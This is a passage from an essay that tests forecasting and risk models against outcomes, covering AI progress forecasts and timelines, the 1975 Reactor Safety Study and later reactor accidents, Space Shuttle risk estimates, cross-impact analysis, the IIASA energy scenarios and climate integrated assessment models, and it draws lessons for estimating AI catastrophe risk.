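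AI systems settled two of the problems within about 15 months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had resolved a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He said he found it "working with Claude" (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

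The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

If we count this as a "yes", the forecasts for 2040 get these Brier scores:

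| Forecast for 2040 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident tenth of experts | 95% or more | 0.0025 or less |
| Upper quartile | 81% | 0.036 |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Lower quartile | 30% | 0.49 |
| Least confident tenth of experts | 10% or less | 0.81 or more |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The result favours an 81% forecast over a 30% one by 2.7 to 1, so if we had trusted two such forecasters equally, we should now put 73% of our trust in the first. We can't learn much more than that from one question, because the forecasters at 81% might give high probabilities to every question about AI progress.

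The forecasts for earlier dates are harder to score. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. The answer to the panel's question is "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. If a human claims the solution with AI's help, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

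In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but awarded no prize. Under its rules, at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. If the organisers wait for the prize, the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the median expert's forecast will score 0.01. If they count what AI had already done by November 2026, it will score 0.81.

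Many of the low forecasts relied on this waiting period. Others came from experts who thought current AI systems couldn't make the conceptual breakthroughs these problems needed. Both groups might have answered 10%, but for very different reasons, as two invented forecasters show:

| | AI solves a problem in time | The institute confirms it in time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts AI | 12.5% | 80% | 10% |
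| Doubts the paperwork | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The first part has now come true. The first forecaster scores 0.77 on it, and the second scores 0.25. The first now has good reason to raise their forecast for the whole question from 10% to 80%, and the second from 10% to 20%. Their original overall forecasts would get the same score whatever the organisers decided, so readers could not tell the two forecasters apart without the steps. Breaking a forecast into parts has this clear advantage even if it doesn't make the original number more accurate.

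Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the panel study, explained his approach in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He found the two-year rule and cut his 2027 forecast to 2%, but gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the median expert. He looks for such "almost legalistic" details because they can decide the answer. That skill will help his Brier score on questions with fine print, but it is little evidence of how well he understands AI.

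In 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a stricter version of the question, which requires an AI system to produce the proof on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish it. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof wouldn't count, because he worked with the system and released computer code instead of a journal article. A forecaster could predict the mathematical progress correctly and still get the question wrong because of the publication requirement.

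Even the organisers of a forecasting survey can misinterpret their own questions. The panel study reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could still have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal published a detailed explanation of the error, and the institute revised its report.

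### Timeline models and remembered predictions

Formal models have a larger role in forecasts of *when* advanced AI will arrive. Compute-based models extend trends in computing power and investment until they reach the amount that an advanced system is supposed to need. If computing power for the largest systems grows by a factor of g each year and the required amount is R times today's, the wait in years is

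log R ÷ log g.

If computing power grows fourfold each year, a system that needs a thousand times today's computing power is about five years away, and one that needs a million times is about ten. If it only doubles each year, they are ten and twenty years away. A thousandfold error about the requirement therefore moves the date by only five or ten years, depending on the growth rate. This makes the models look more robust than they are, because the requirement is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that several models assume a human-level system needs about as many computations as a human brain. If that isn't what limits AI, more careful estimates of computing power won't help. These calculations also leave out whether people would lose control of the system.

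Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models and prediction markets now put the most likely date for artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. The most recent large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey a year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also depends on companies adopting the technology, was 2116. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues want independent critics to examine influential compute-based models and compare their predictions with events, because too few forecasts have resolved to judge calibration.

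They see the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across several methods. But surveys, markets and models are all influenced by the same AI news, so they may be less independent than they seem. A 13-year change in one year also suggests that the earlier survey missed something. Good forecasters change their minds when evidence surprises them, but they shouldn't expect their forecasts to keep moving in the same direction.

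Most public predictions about AI don't come from a stated model. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, and gave a timeline of "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was still "very far away" from making a serious contribution to any of the prize problems.

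Hassabis's prediction now looks far more perceptive. AI settled the problem about two months after his deadline, although the announcement came from OpenAI and he had predicted that his own company would succeed. Mayland said the biggest factor in his forecast was how much to trust Hassabis, and considering this helped him. But the episode may not show how reliable such predictions are in general, because we probably hear most about the ones that came true.

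Suppose 100 people each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true. About five will be right. If writers mention each success ten times as often as each failure, successes will make up about a third of the predictions readers see (50 out of 145). Readers will think bold predictions are nearly seven times as reliable as they are. Pessimists can benefit from the same effect if people remember only the products companies announced and never delivered.

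Long scenarios are even easier to remember selectively, because each one contains many claims. Suppose a story makes 30 predictions. Twenty continue existing trends and have a 90% chance each of being right, while ten are bold and have a 10% chance each. The writer can expect 19 successes, which sounds impressive, but someone who extended the trends and rejected every bold claim would expect to be right 27 times. To grade the story fairly, someone would need a list of its claims and their probabilities, recorded before the events, and would compare its score with that of a simple rule.

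The tournament and the panel avoid most of this problem by publishing their questions in advance, but somebody still has to choose the questions. The four AI outcomes in the tournament's accuracy check all measured what systems could do. Faster progress than expected is a good reason to raise the first of Carlsmith's six probabilities, that the technology will exist. It is much weaker evidence about whether the systems will be misaligned or whether people could contain them, and most of the disagreement about the risk is over those steps.

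## Reactor and spacecraft risk models checked against accidents

AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to check their estimates against, but engineers have estimated the risk of disaster for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and some of those disasters have since happened.

The best-known of these estimates comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). About 60 people, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, spent three years and about $4 million estimating how often a reactor core would melt. They had to calculate the rate because American commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and no core had melted.

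### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, then branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, so each path is one possible accident. A fault tree, which Barrett and Baum also drew for superintelligence, gives the probability for a branch by tracing a safety system's failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes. The team could therefore estimate how often a system would fail even if it never had, as long as they had data on its parts.

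A fault tree joins failures with AND gates, where everything below the gate must fail, and OR gates, where one failure is enough. Suppose emergency cooling needs water from a tank, and either of two pumps can deliver it. Cooling fails if both pumps fail (an AND gate), or if the valve on the tank sticks shut (an OR gate connects the valve to the pair of pumps). With invented chances of 1% for each pump and 0.02% for the valve:

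P(both pumps fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(cooling fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.0002) ≈ 0.0003

If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, then according to the event tree, this path leads to a melted core about once in 3.3 million reactor-years (0.001 × 0.0003). Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in a melted core gives the total frequency of core melt.

Now suppose both pumps use the same power supply, which fails 0.1% of the time. Each pump still fails 1% of the time overall, but a tenth of those failures stop both pumps at once.

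| | Independent pumps | Shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| One pump fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both pumps fail (AND) | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Valve sticks shut | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Cooling fails (OR) | 0.0003 | 0.00128 |

Cooling now fails about four times as often, and testing the pumps one at a time could not reveal this. The mistake would also lead to bad decisions. In the first tree, adding a third pump makes it 100 times less likely that all the pumps fail, but if the third pump shares the others' power supply, it reduces that chance by only about 7%.

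### The estimate and its reviewers

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. They accepted that nobody could prove the study included every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much. In their public summary, they said that 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor hitting an American population centre.

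After a long controversy, the commission asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

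Their most striking example is the Rasmussen team's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion, but if 1% of single failures involve all three rods, it is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". Froolow's geometric mean lowered the estimate of AI risk in the same way.

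The reviewers also pointed out that the team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shut-off that made one type of core melt ten times less likely in the calculations.

Understating the uncertainty matters even if the central figure is right. Rasmussen's team usually reported medians, and some readers mistook them for means. Suppose the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 90% of them lie within a factor f of the median. Then

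mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln f ÷ 1.645.

With a median of 1 in 20,000 and an error factor of 5, the mean is about 1 in 12,400. With an error factor of 20 (an invented figure), the mean is about 1 in 3,800. Widening the error range alone therefore more than triples the expected number of accidents.

In a January 1979 policy statement, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the public summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it supported wider use of the method, including parts of the study that had adequate data.

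### Finding weak points

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules didn't reflect this. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock's short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the accident restored support for risk assessment. Official inquiries called for more of it, and by 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing, reactor design, and deciding what to research and inspect.

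The accident supports the study's list of dangers much better than its estimate of the total probability of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors by 1978. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 1.5%. Even at the top of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, it was only about 7%.

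A model can help people find weak points even if its total is inaccurate. If every failure rate in a fault tree with only OR gates is three times too high, the total is also about three times too high, but the largest contributor stays the same. In one of the two reactors, Rasmussen's team found that a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way, was the main contributor to the risk of a core melt. By 1978, the problem had been fixed at the reactors that had it. This made the original estimate out of date, so a useful model can become less accurate because people act on it.

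But a fault tree can rank only the dangers someone has put in it. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables and disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Lewis and colleagues noted that a reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The engineers had probably paid too little attention to what the main trees left out, like the mechanics who overlooked the missing branches of a car diagram.

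Rasmussen's team analysed the fire in an appendix and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have melted the core. Four valves had failed after five and a half hours, and part of the calculation assumed that they could have failed at any moment, with a 63% chance of failing sooner. In fact, all four failed because they had used up the compressed air in a tank they shared, so the time of failure depended on how long the air lasted.

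### Predicted and observed core melts

Enough accidents have now happened for a rough check of the total, but the result depends heavily on what we count. Visualizing Energy counts ten accidents that damaged a reactor core in just over 19,000 reactor-years worldwide through 2021, treating the three melted cores at Fukushima as one event. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or four accidents in 14,816 reactor-years. The other rows below use the same worldwide total as Visualizing Energy, except the last, which uses a rough figure for the United States.

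| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 19,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| The same, with three events at Fukushima | 5 | 19,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| Core melts, by Rose and Sweeting's count | 4 | 14,816 | 1 in 3,704 |
| All core damage | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with three events at Fukushima | 12 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
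| Core melts at large US water-cooled reactors | 1 | over 4,000 | below 1 in 4,000 |

The worldwide rates are 3 to 13 times the predicted 1 in 20,000. If that prediction were right for every reactor, we would expect about one accident in 19,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 7%. Even at a rate of 1 in 4,000, the chance of ten or more would be about 2%.

However, Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The last row is the fairest comparison, but it contains only one accident. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18%, so the American record alone can't show that the estimate was wrong.

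Counting military reactors also changes the comparison. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites a total of about 20 core melts since the early 1950s, but the rate also depends on how many years those reactors ran. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, named after the study's official number, was published in 1981, before Chernobyl and Fukushima. It used three sets of reactors, one of which included the US Navy's, and concluded that the study could not have underestimated the chance of a core melt.

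An average over the whole history may also be a poor guide to the risk today. Visualizing Energy thinks the true risk is significantly lower than its simple count suggests, whereas Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that accidents costing more than $20 million became much rarer after Chernobyl, but that their rate has barely changed since. Most of those accidents didn't damage a core, so we may not learn much about meltdowns from them.

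We can also roughly compare the fault trees with unstructured judgment. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, US officials in 1957 used a poll of experts to estimate the chance of a major release of radioactivity at around one in a million per reactor-year. If we count Chernobyl and Fukushima as major releases, the worldwide rate is about one per 9,500 reactor-years, roughly 100 times higher. The fault trees came much closer to the observed rate of core melts. But a major release is a different event from a core melt, and the experts in 1957 had far less operating experience to draw on, so this is only weak evidence for formal models.

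### The Space Shuttle

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. According to Feynman, a safety officer had reached a figure close to the engineers'. The officer had found 121 failures in about 2,900 rocket launches, or 1 in 24, and Feynman thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

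NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68: *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of at least two losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and less than one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Both groups used judgment rather than a complete fault tree, so the engineers' success shows that informal estimates can be good when people know the hardware and the record of similar machines.

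Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA used a detailed risk model to estimate how risky the early flights had been. It put the risk of losing the Shuttle at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*. For the final flights, the estimate was about 1 in 90. If the early figures are right, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and had a 6% chance of losing none.

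Even after *Challenger*, engineers could hardly tell from the flight record alone whether the risk was 1 in 100 per flight or about ten times higher. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is 0.79% if the risk is always 1 in 100, and 0.71% under NASA's later, higher estimates. To tell them apart, engineers needed evidence about the parts, including damage that had not yet destroyed a Shuttle. But NASA made the later estimates with knowledge of both accidents, so they don't show that the model would have predicted the early risk.

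### What AI risk modellers lack

Reactor and Shuttle engineers knew what their machines were made of. They could draw a cooling system because people had designed every pipe and valve for a purpose. Touzet and colleagues explain that advanced AI systems aren't assembled from parts that people designed and can understand one by one. Developers train them on data and have no complete plan of how they work inside.

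The engineers also had failure data. Even for accidents that no reactor had suffered, Rasmussen's team could use records of pump and valve failures in other industries. Lewis and colleagues thought this was reasonable, though some of the data were "very skimpy". AI developers can measure how often a system fails a test, but they have no comparable records of events such as a highly capable system escaping human control.

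The list of ways to fail was also shorter for reactors. A large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, so Rasmussen's team could work backwards from that one event. The Browns Ferry fire shows that even this list was hard to complete. There is no known event that every path to an AI catastrophe must pass through. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and limit the ways nuclear and aerospace systems fail, but that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended environments.

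Rasmussen's team had all three advantages and still understated their uncertainty, so modellers of AI catastrophe should probably use much wider ranges than a factor of five. For cases with too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to map how accidents could unfold and giving upper and lower limits where possible, without pressure to put a number on everything else. An AI risk modeller could follow this by giving a step a range of 1% to 50%, and accepting that the range for the final answer will be at least as wide in proportion.

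## Energy, climate and technology-assessment models

A model of AI's future has to cover companies, governments and inventions that don't exist yet. It therefore has more in common with the models people have used since the 1960s to forecast technology, energy use and the cost of climate change than with models of a reactor or a Shuttle, whose parts engineers can test. We can compare some of these forecasts with what happened, and for others we can at least find out which inputs determined the results.

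### Cross-impact analysis as a forecasting tool

Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* that he and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first used it in *Future*, a game that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, then turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. The probabilities came largely from Gordon and Helmer's judgment. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a computer to play the game many times and count how often each event occurred.

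The method spread quickly. Teachers adapted the game for classes on urban crises, French consultants applied the method to air traffic in Paris and to nuclear power, and the CIA used it to study the future of Rhodesia. Hilborn (1974) wrote in *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices* that resource scientists often used it. By the end of the decade, there were at least seven versions. Schindler (1979), a US Navy lieutenant, reviewed them as aids for decisions in a crisis in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*.

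The versions differed on basic points, such as whether an expert's starting probability for one event already allows for the others. How the computer runs the game can also matter, as an example in Gordon's history shows. Experts judged five possible developments in the chemical industry, including more government intervention in innovation. Gordon then made that intervention certain and ran the program to see the effect on the other four.

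| Development | Experts' starting estimate | Experts' estimate if government intervenes | Halfway between | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Computers do much of chemical research | 25% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 8.5% | 9% |
| Returns on conventional research fall | 20% | 40% | 30% | 29% |

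Gordon presents the rise from 20% to 29% in the last row as the main consequence of intervention. But the experts had already said that intervention would raise the figure to 40%. The program's results are all about halfway between the experts' two answers, almost certainly because it processes the events in random order. In half the runs, the intervention comes after the program has determined whether returns fall, and so can't affect that outcome. The random ordering therefore removes about half the effect the experts expected, and a reader who saw only the 29% would have no reason to suspect this.

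By 1976 the method was controversial enough for McLean to publish a paper called *Does cross-impact forecasting have a future?* Weimer-Jehle later presented his simpler version partly as an answer to the critics. Gordon himself concedes that some uses of the method rest on an "unproved" assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. He also admits that participants are likely to lose concentration before they finish, since a study of 40 events needs 1,560 judgments.

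Cross-impact analysis is still used in scenarios for energy and climate policy, mostly in Weimer-Jehle's version, which doesn't use probabilities. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends that version so that analysts can vary the influence scores and look for futures that a single matrix would miss. This deals with structural uncertainty more directly than most of the AI models do. Ross describes the method as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold" and warns against treating its results as good enough to set policy. He also cites the criticism that versions without probabilities can't guarantee a cautious estimate of risk.

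### The IIASA energy study

Helmer later took cross-impact games to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna where scientists from East and West worked together. The institute's largest project at the time was a seven-year study of the world's energy future, which involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries and cost at least $6.5 million. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contains two scenarios for 1980 to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low.

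The team divided the world into seven regions and used three computer models. The first estimated how much energy people would need. The second, MESSAGE, found the cheapest way to supply it within limits the team set, such as how much coal a region could mine each year. The third calculated the investment, land and labour this would require. The team's main diagram shows the results then returning to the first model, and the process repeating until the three models' results were consistent.

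Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models and ended up writing *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983). He wanted to know what the models added to the numbers that went into them, so he tried to reproduce the scenarios with a hand calculator. He took the study's demand for electricity and liquid fuels as given and used a simple procedure:

1. Start with the cheapest source of energy.
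2. Use as much of it as the team's limits allow.
3. Move on to the next cheapest, and stop when supply meets demand.

The results were nearly identical to the published scenarios. In the region that includes Western Europe and Japan, for example, the team had set an upper limit on coal mining that rose from 550 units in 1980 to 1,000 in 2015, and in the high-growth scenario MESSAGE's coal output equaled that limit in every period. For electricity in the same scenario, the calculator and computer results agreed completely until 2010.

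Keepin attributes this to limits so tight that they left the program almost nothing to choose. Suppose a shopper must buy ten pieces of fruit from a shop that has only six apples and four pears. A program that searches for the cheapest basket will always return all ten, whatever they cost, so the person who decided the shop's stock determined the result.

He also found that the loop in the diagram didn't work as drawn, because the link from the third model back to the first existed only "in theory". The team changed the important assumptions informally, outside the computer. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied how the institute had come to present this process as a formal one. Keepin and Wynne published their findings together in *Nature* in 1984. In a longer article, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), Keepin wrote that several of the main results were inputs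 that "pass through the models unchanged".

### A 2% difference in cost

Where the limits left a choice, small differences in cost decided it. The team assumed these electricity costs, in 1975 dollars per kilowatt-year. I added the last column, which raises the nuclear costs by 16%.

| Source | While cheap uranium lasts | After it runs out | After it runs out, nuclear 16% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
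| Conventional nuclear reactor | **136** | 146 | 169 |
| Fast breeder reactor, which makes its own fuel | 143 | **143** | 166 |
| Coal | 152–154 | 152–154 | **152–154** |

A different source is cheapest in each column. In MESSAGE, cheap uranium ran out in Western Europe and Japan in about 2005. Breeders then became 2% cheaper than conventional reactors, and the model added them as fast as the limits allowed. Nobody could know costs 25 years ahead to within 2%. By 1982 the real costs of both coal and nuclear electricity had more than doubled, with nuclear rising faster in most countries.

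Keepin then changed the low-growth scenario for the United States and Canada. He raised nuclear costs by 16% and the limit on coal by what he described as 7%. By his calculation, coal's share of electricity in 2030 rose from 8% to 85%, and nuclear power's fell from 77% to zero.

The institute's final report tested higher costs by doubling the cost of every source of electricity at once. The cheapest source stayed the cheapest, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. When a 1975 institute report varied the costs separately in an earlier version of the model, one technology's share of the energy supply ranged from zero to over 70%, but the final report didn't mention this result.

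### The institute's reply

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (Häfele and Rogner, 1984). They said Keepin had misunderstood the models, which were meant to make sure that thousands of assumptions about different regions and fuels were consistent with each other, not to predict the future. They added that everyone who works with this type of program knows it can flip from one energy source to another, and wrote that "there is nothing easier than a solved problem," since the program's answers look obvious afterwards.

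They also defended the limits. Coal experts had worked out how much each region could mine, ship and unload, and Keepin could do the rest on a calculator only after this "painstaking" work was done. If the limits left few options, they argued, this showed that the world had fewer options than people thought.

Häfele and Rogner also ran Keepin's changes through MESSAGE itself. The table gives electricity in the United States and Canada in 2030, in gigawatt-years. A gigawatt-year is roughly what a large power station produces in a year.

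| Source | Original scenario | Keepin's calculation | Institute's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 52 | about 540 | 382 |
| Conventional reactors | 190 | 0 | 123 |
| Breeder reactors | 301 | 0 | 37 |

Nuclear power did not disappear. Häfele and Rogner traced the difference to Keepin's "7%", which compared total coal use over 50 years with the total the limits allowed. He had raised the limit for 2030 by almost 40%. They were right that this is not a minor change, and a consistency check can catch this kind of mistake.

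But Häfele and Rogner's rerun supports Keepin's main point. When they raised nuclear costs by 16% and the coal limit by only 7%, nuclear electricity fell by two-thirds and coal rose sevenfold. Both sides agree that the limits largely determined the result, but they disagree about how well founded the limits were. Häfele and Rogner say the limits came from years of research, whereas Keepin points out that the report gives little evidence for many of the key inputs and calls some of them "guesstimates".

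Keepin's criticism matters most for the conclusions the team called robust. One was that nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 under either scenario. Because both scenarios used the same costs, their agreement is much weaker evidence for that conclusion. Reaching that share would have meant finishing a large nuclear plant every four to six days for 50 years. In the low-growth scenario, nuclear power supplies 5.2 terawatts of primary energy in 2030. In recent years it has supplied less than 1 terawatt, and breeders have contributed almost nothing.

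Simple arithmetic did better than the institute's models. Häfele and Rogner explain that 8 billion people using 2 kilowatts each would need 16 terawatts in 2030, and that 3 kilowatts each would take 24. There are now just over 8 billion people, and they use about 2.4 kilowatts each, or roughly 20 terawatts. Anyone could have followed that calculation and argued about the one number that mattered, how much energy each person would use. Descendants of MESSAGE, one of the institute's models, still produce scenarios for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, though.

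### Forecasts of American energy use

Other forecasters, like the IIASA team, expected too much growth. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed dozens of 1970s forecasts of US energy use in 2000. Actual use was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost every forecaster had thought such a low figure implausible. They hadn't foreseen how much energy the economy would save after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and they were too sure of their estimates.

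A rough calculation shows how much energy forecasts depended on the assumed growth rate. The United States used about 76 exajoules in 1975. Energy use had grown by about 4% a year before the 1973 oil embargo, and at that rate it would have reached 203 exajoules by 2000. It actually grew by an average of 1.3% a year. Adding hundreds of equations for industries and appliances can't correct for a growth rate that is three times too high, and may make the error harder to spot. Craig and colleagues warn that in very detailed models "deeply buried assumptions" can drive the main results in ways that are hard to understand.

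William Ascher had reached a similar conclusion in his 1978 book *Forecasting*, which compared past forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He found that accuracy depended more on a forecast's core assumptions than on the sophistication of its method. Ascher also described "assumption drag", in which forecasters keep using an assumption after the evidence no longer supports it. A complicated model probably makes this worse if it takes years to build, because its assumptions have more time to go out of date. The SaferAI models of cyberattacks have a similar problem, since AI systems can become too capable for the benchmarks while experts are still giving their estimates.

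One forecast in Craig and colleagues' review did anticipate low energy use. Amory Lovins made it in a 1976 essay arguing for efficiency and small-scale renewable energy. This gives only limited support to narrative arguments, because Lovins expected far more renewable energy by 2000 than the country had, and because we remember his essay partly for a surprising claim that came true.

Numbers can also make a plan look authoritative when it isn't based on a model. In 1973 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop importing oil by 1980 and presented a graph showing how, but imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. According to Craig and colleagues, one of whom worked in Washington at the time, the graph was based on little or no analysis.

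Craig and colleagues don't think better models would solve the problem. They use Hodges and Dewar's test for whether anyone can validate a model well enough to rely on its predictions. The situation being modeled must be observable, with plenty of accurate data, and its structure must stay the same over time and when conditions outside the model change. A satellite's orbit passes, but energy use fails because people invent things and change their habits. AI development seems even less likely to pass, since AI could change how quickly people invent things.

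They still see uses for such models. A model can help people from different fields talk to each other, and it can reveal gaps in the data or a problem in time to prevent it. If people prevent the problem, the forecast turns out wrong, so accuracy isn't always a fair test. But this reasoning could too easily excuse every failed forecast, and Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely look back at their past work.

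### Climate damage and the Pindyck debate

Integrated assessment models combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In a 2013 article, the economist Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy and said they create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

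One of his targets was the damage function, the formula that turns a rise in temperature into a loss of income. Economists have some evidence about small rises but none about very large ones, so modellers have to choose the shape of the curve. Suppose we believe that 2°C of warming would cost 1% of the world's income (an invented figure), and that the loss grows with some power of the temperature:

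loss = 1% × (warming ÷ 2°C)ⁿ

| Warming | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 6°C | 9% | 27% | 81% |

All three curves fit the evidence at 2°C equally well, but at 6°C one implies a bad recession and another implies the end of the modern economy. The model provides no way to determine which curve is right.

Another target was the discount rate, which sets how much we should pay now to prevent damage later. Economists often calculate it as

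r = δ + ηg,

where g is the growth of income per person, η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people, and δ is how much less we care about people simply because they live later. Suppose g is 2%, η is 1, and climate change will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. If δ is 0.1%, preventing that damage is worth $125 billion today. If δ is 3%, it is worth $7.6 billion. The choice of δ is partly ethical, so more research on the climate can't settle it.

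Pindyck's third complaint is the most relevant to AI. He argued that the case for strict climate policy depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, and that the models provide no information about that chance.

Supporters of the models, including John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, replied that nobody should expect the models to produce a single correct number. They show what follows from a set of assumptions and help people compare policies. Metcalf and Stock stressed that US agencies need some figure for the cost of carbon when they write regulations. Leaving it out in effect sets it at zero, which a US appeals court had already rejected. If officials must use a number, it is better to use one whose assumptions critics can see and change.

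This is a strong reply to anyone who wants no number at all, but Pindyck suggested instead asking experts directly how likely climate change is to cause a very large loss of income, and using a much simpler calculation. The experts he asked gave widely varying answers. His method relies on judgment at least as much as the models do, but it makes the judgment about catastrophe visible to readers.

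Models are also of limited help in comparing policies. Suppose a sea wall would cost $50 billion now and prevent the $1 trillion of damage. It is a bargain if δ is 0.1% but a waste of money if δ is 3%. The model is reliable only for choices that stay the same across the range of values of δ that people might reasonably hold.

### California's oil platforms

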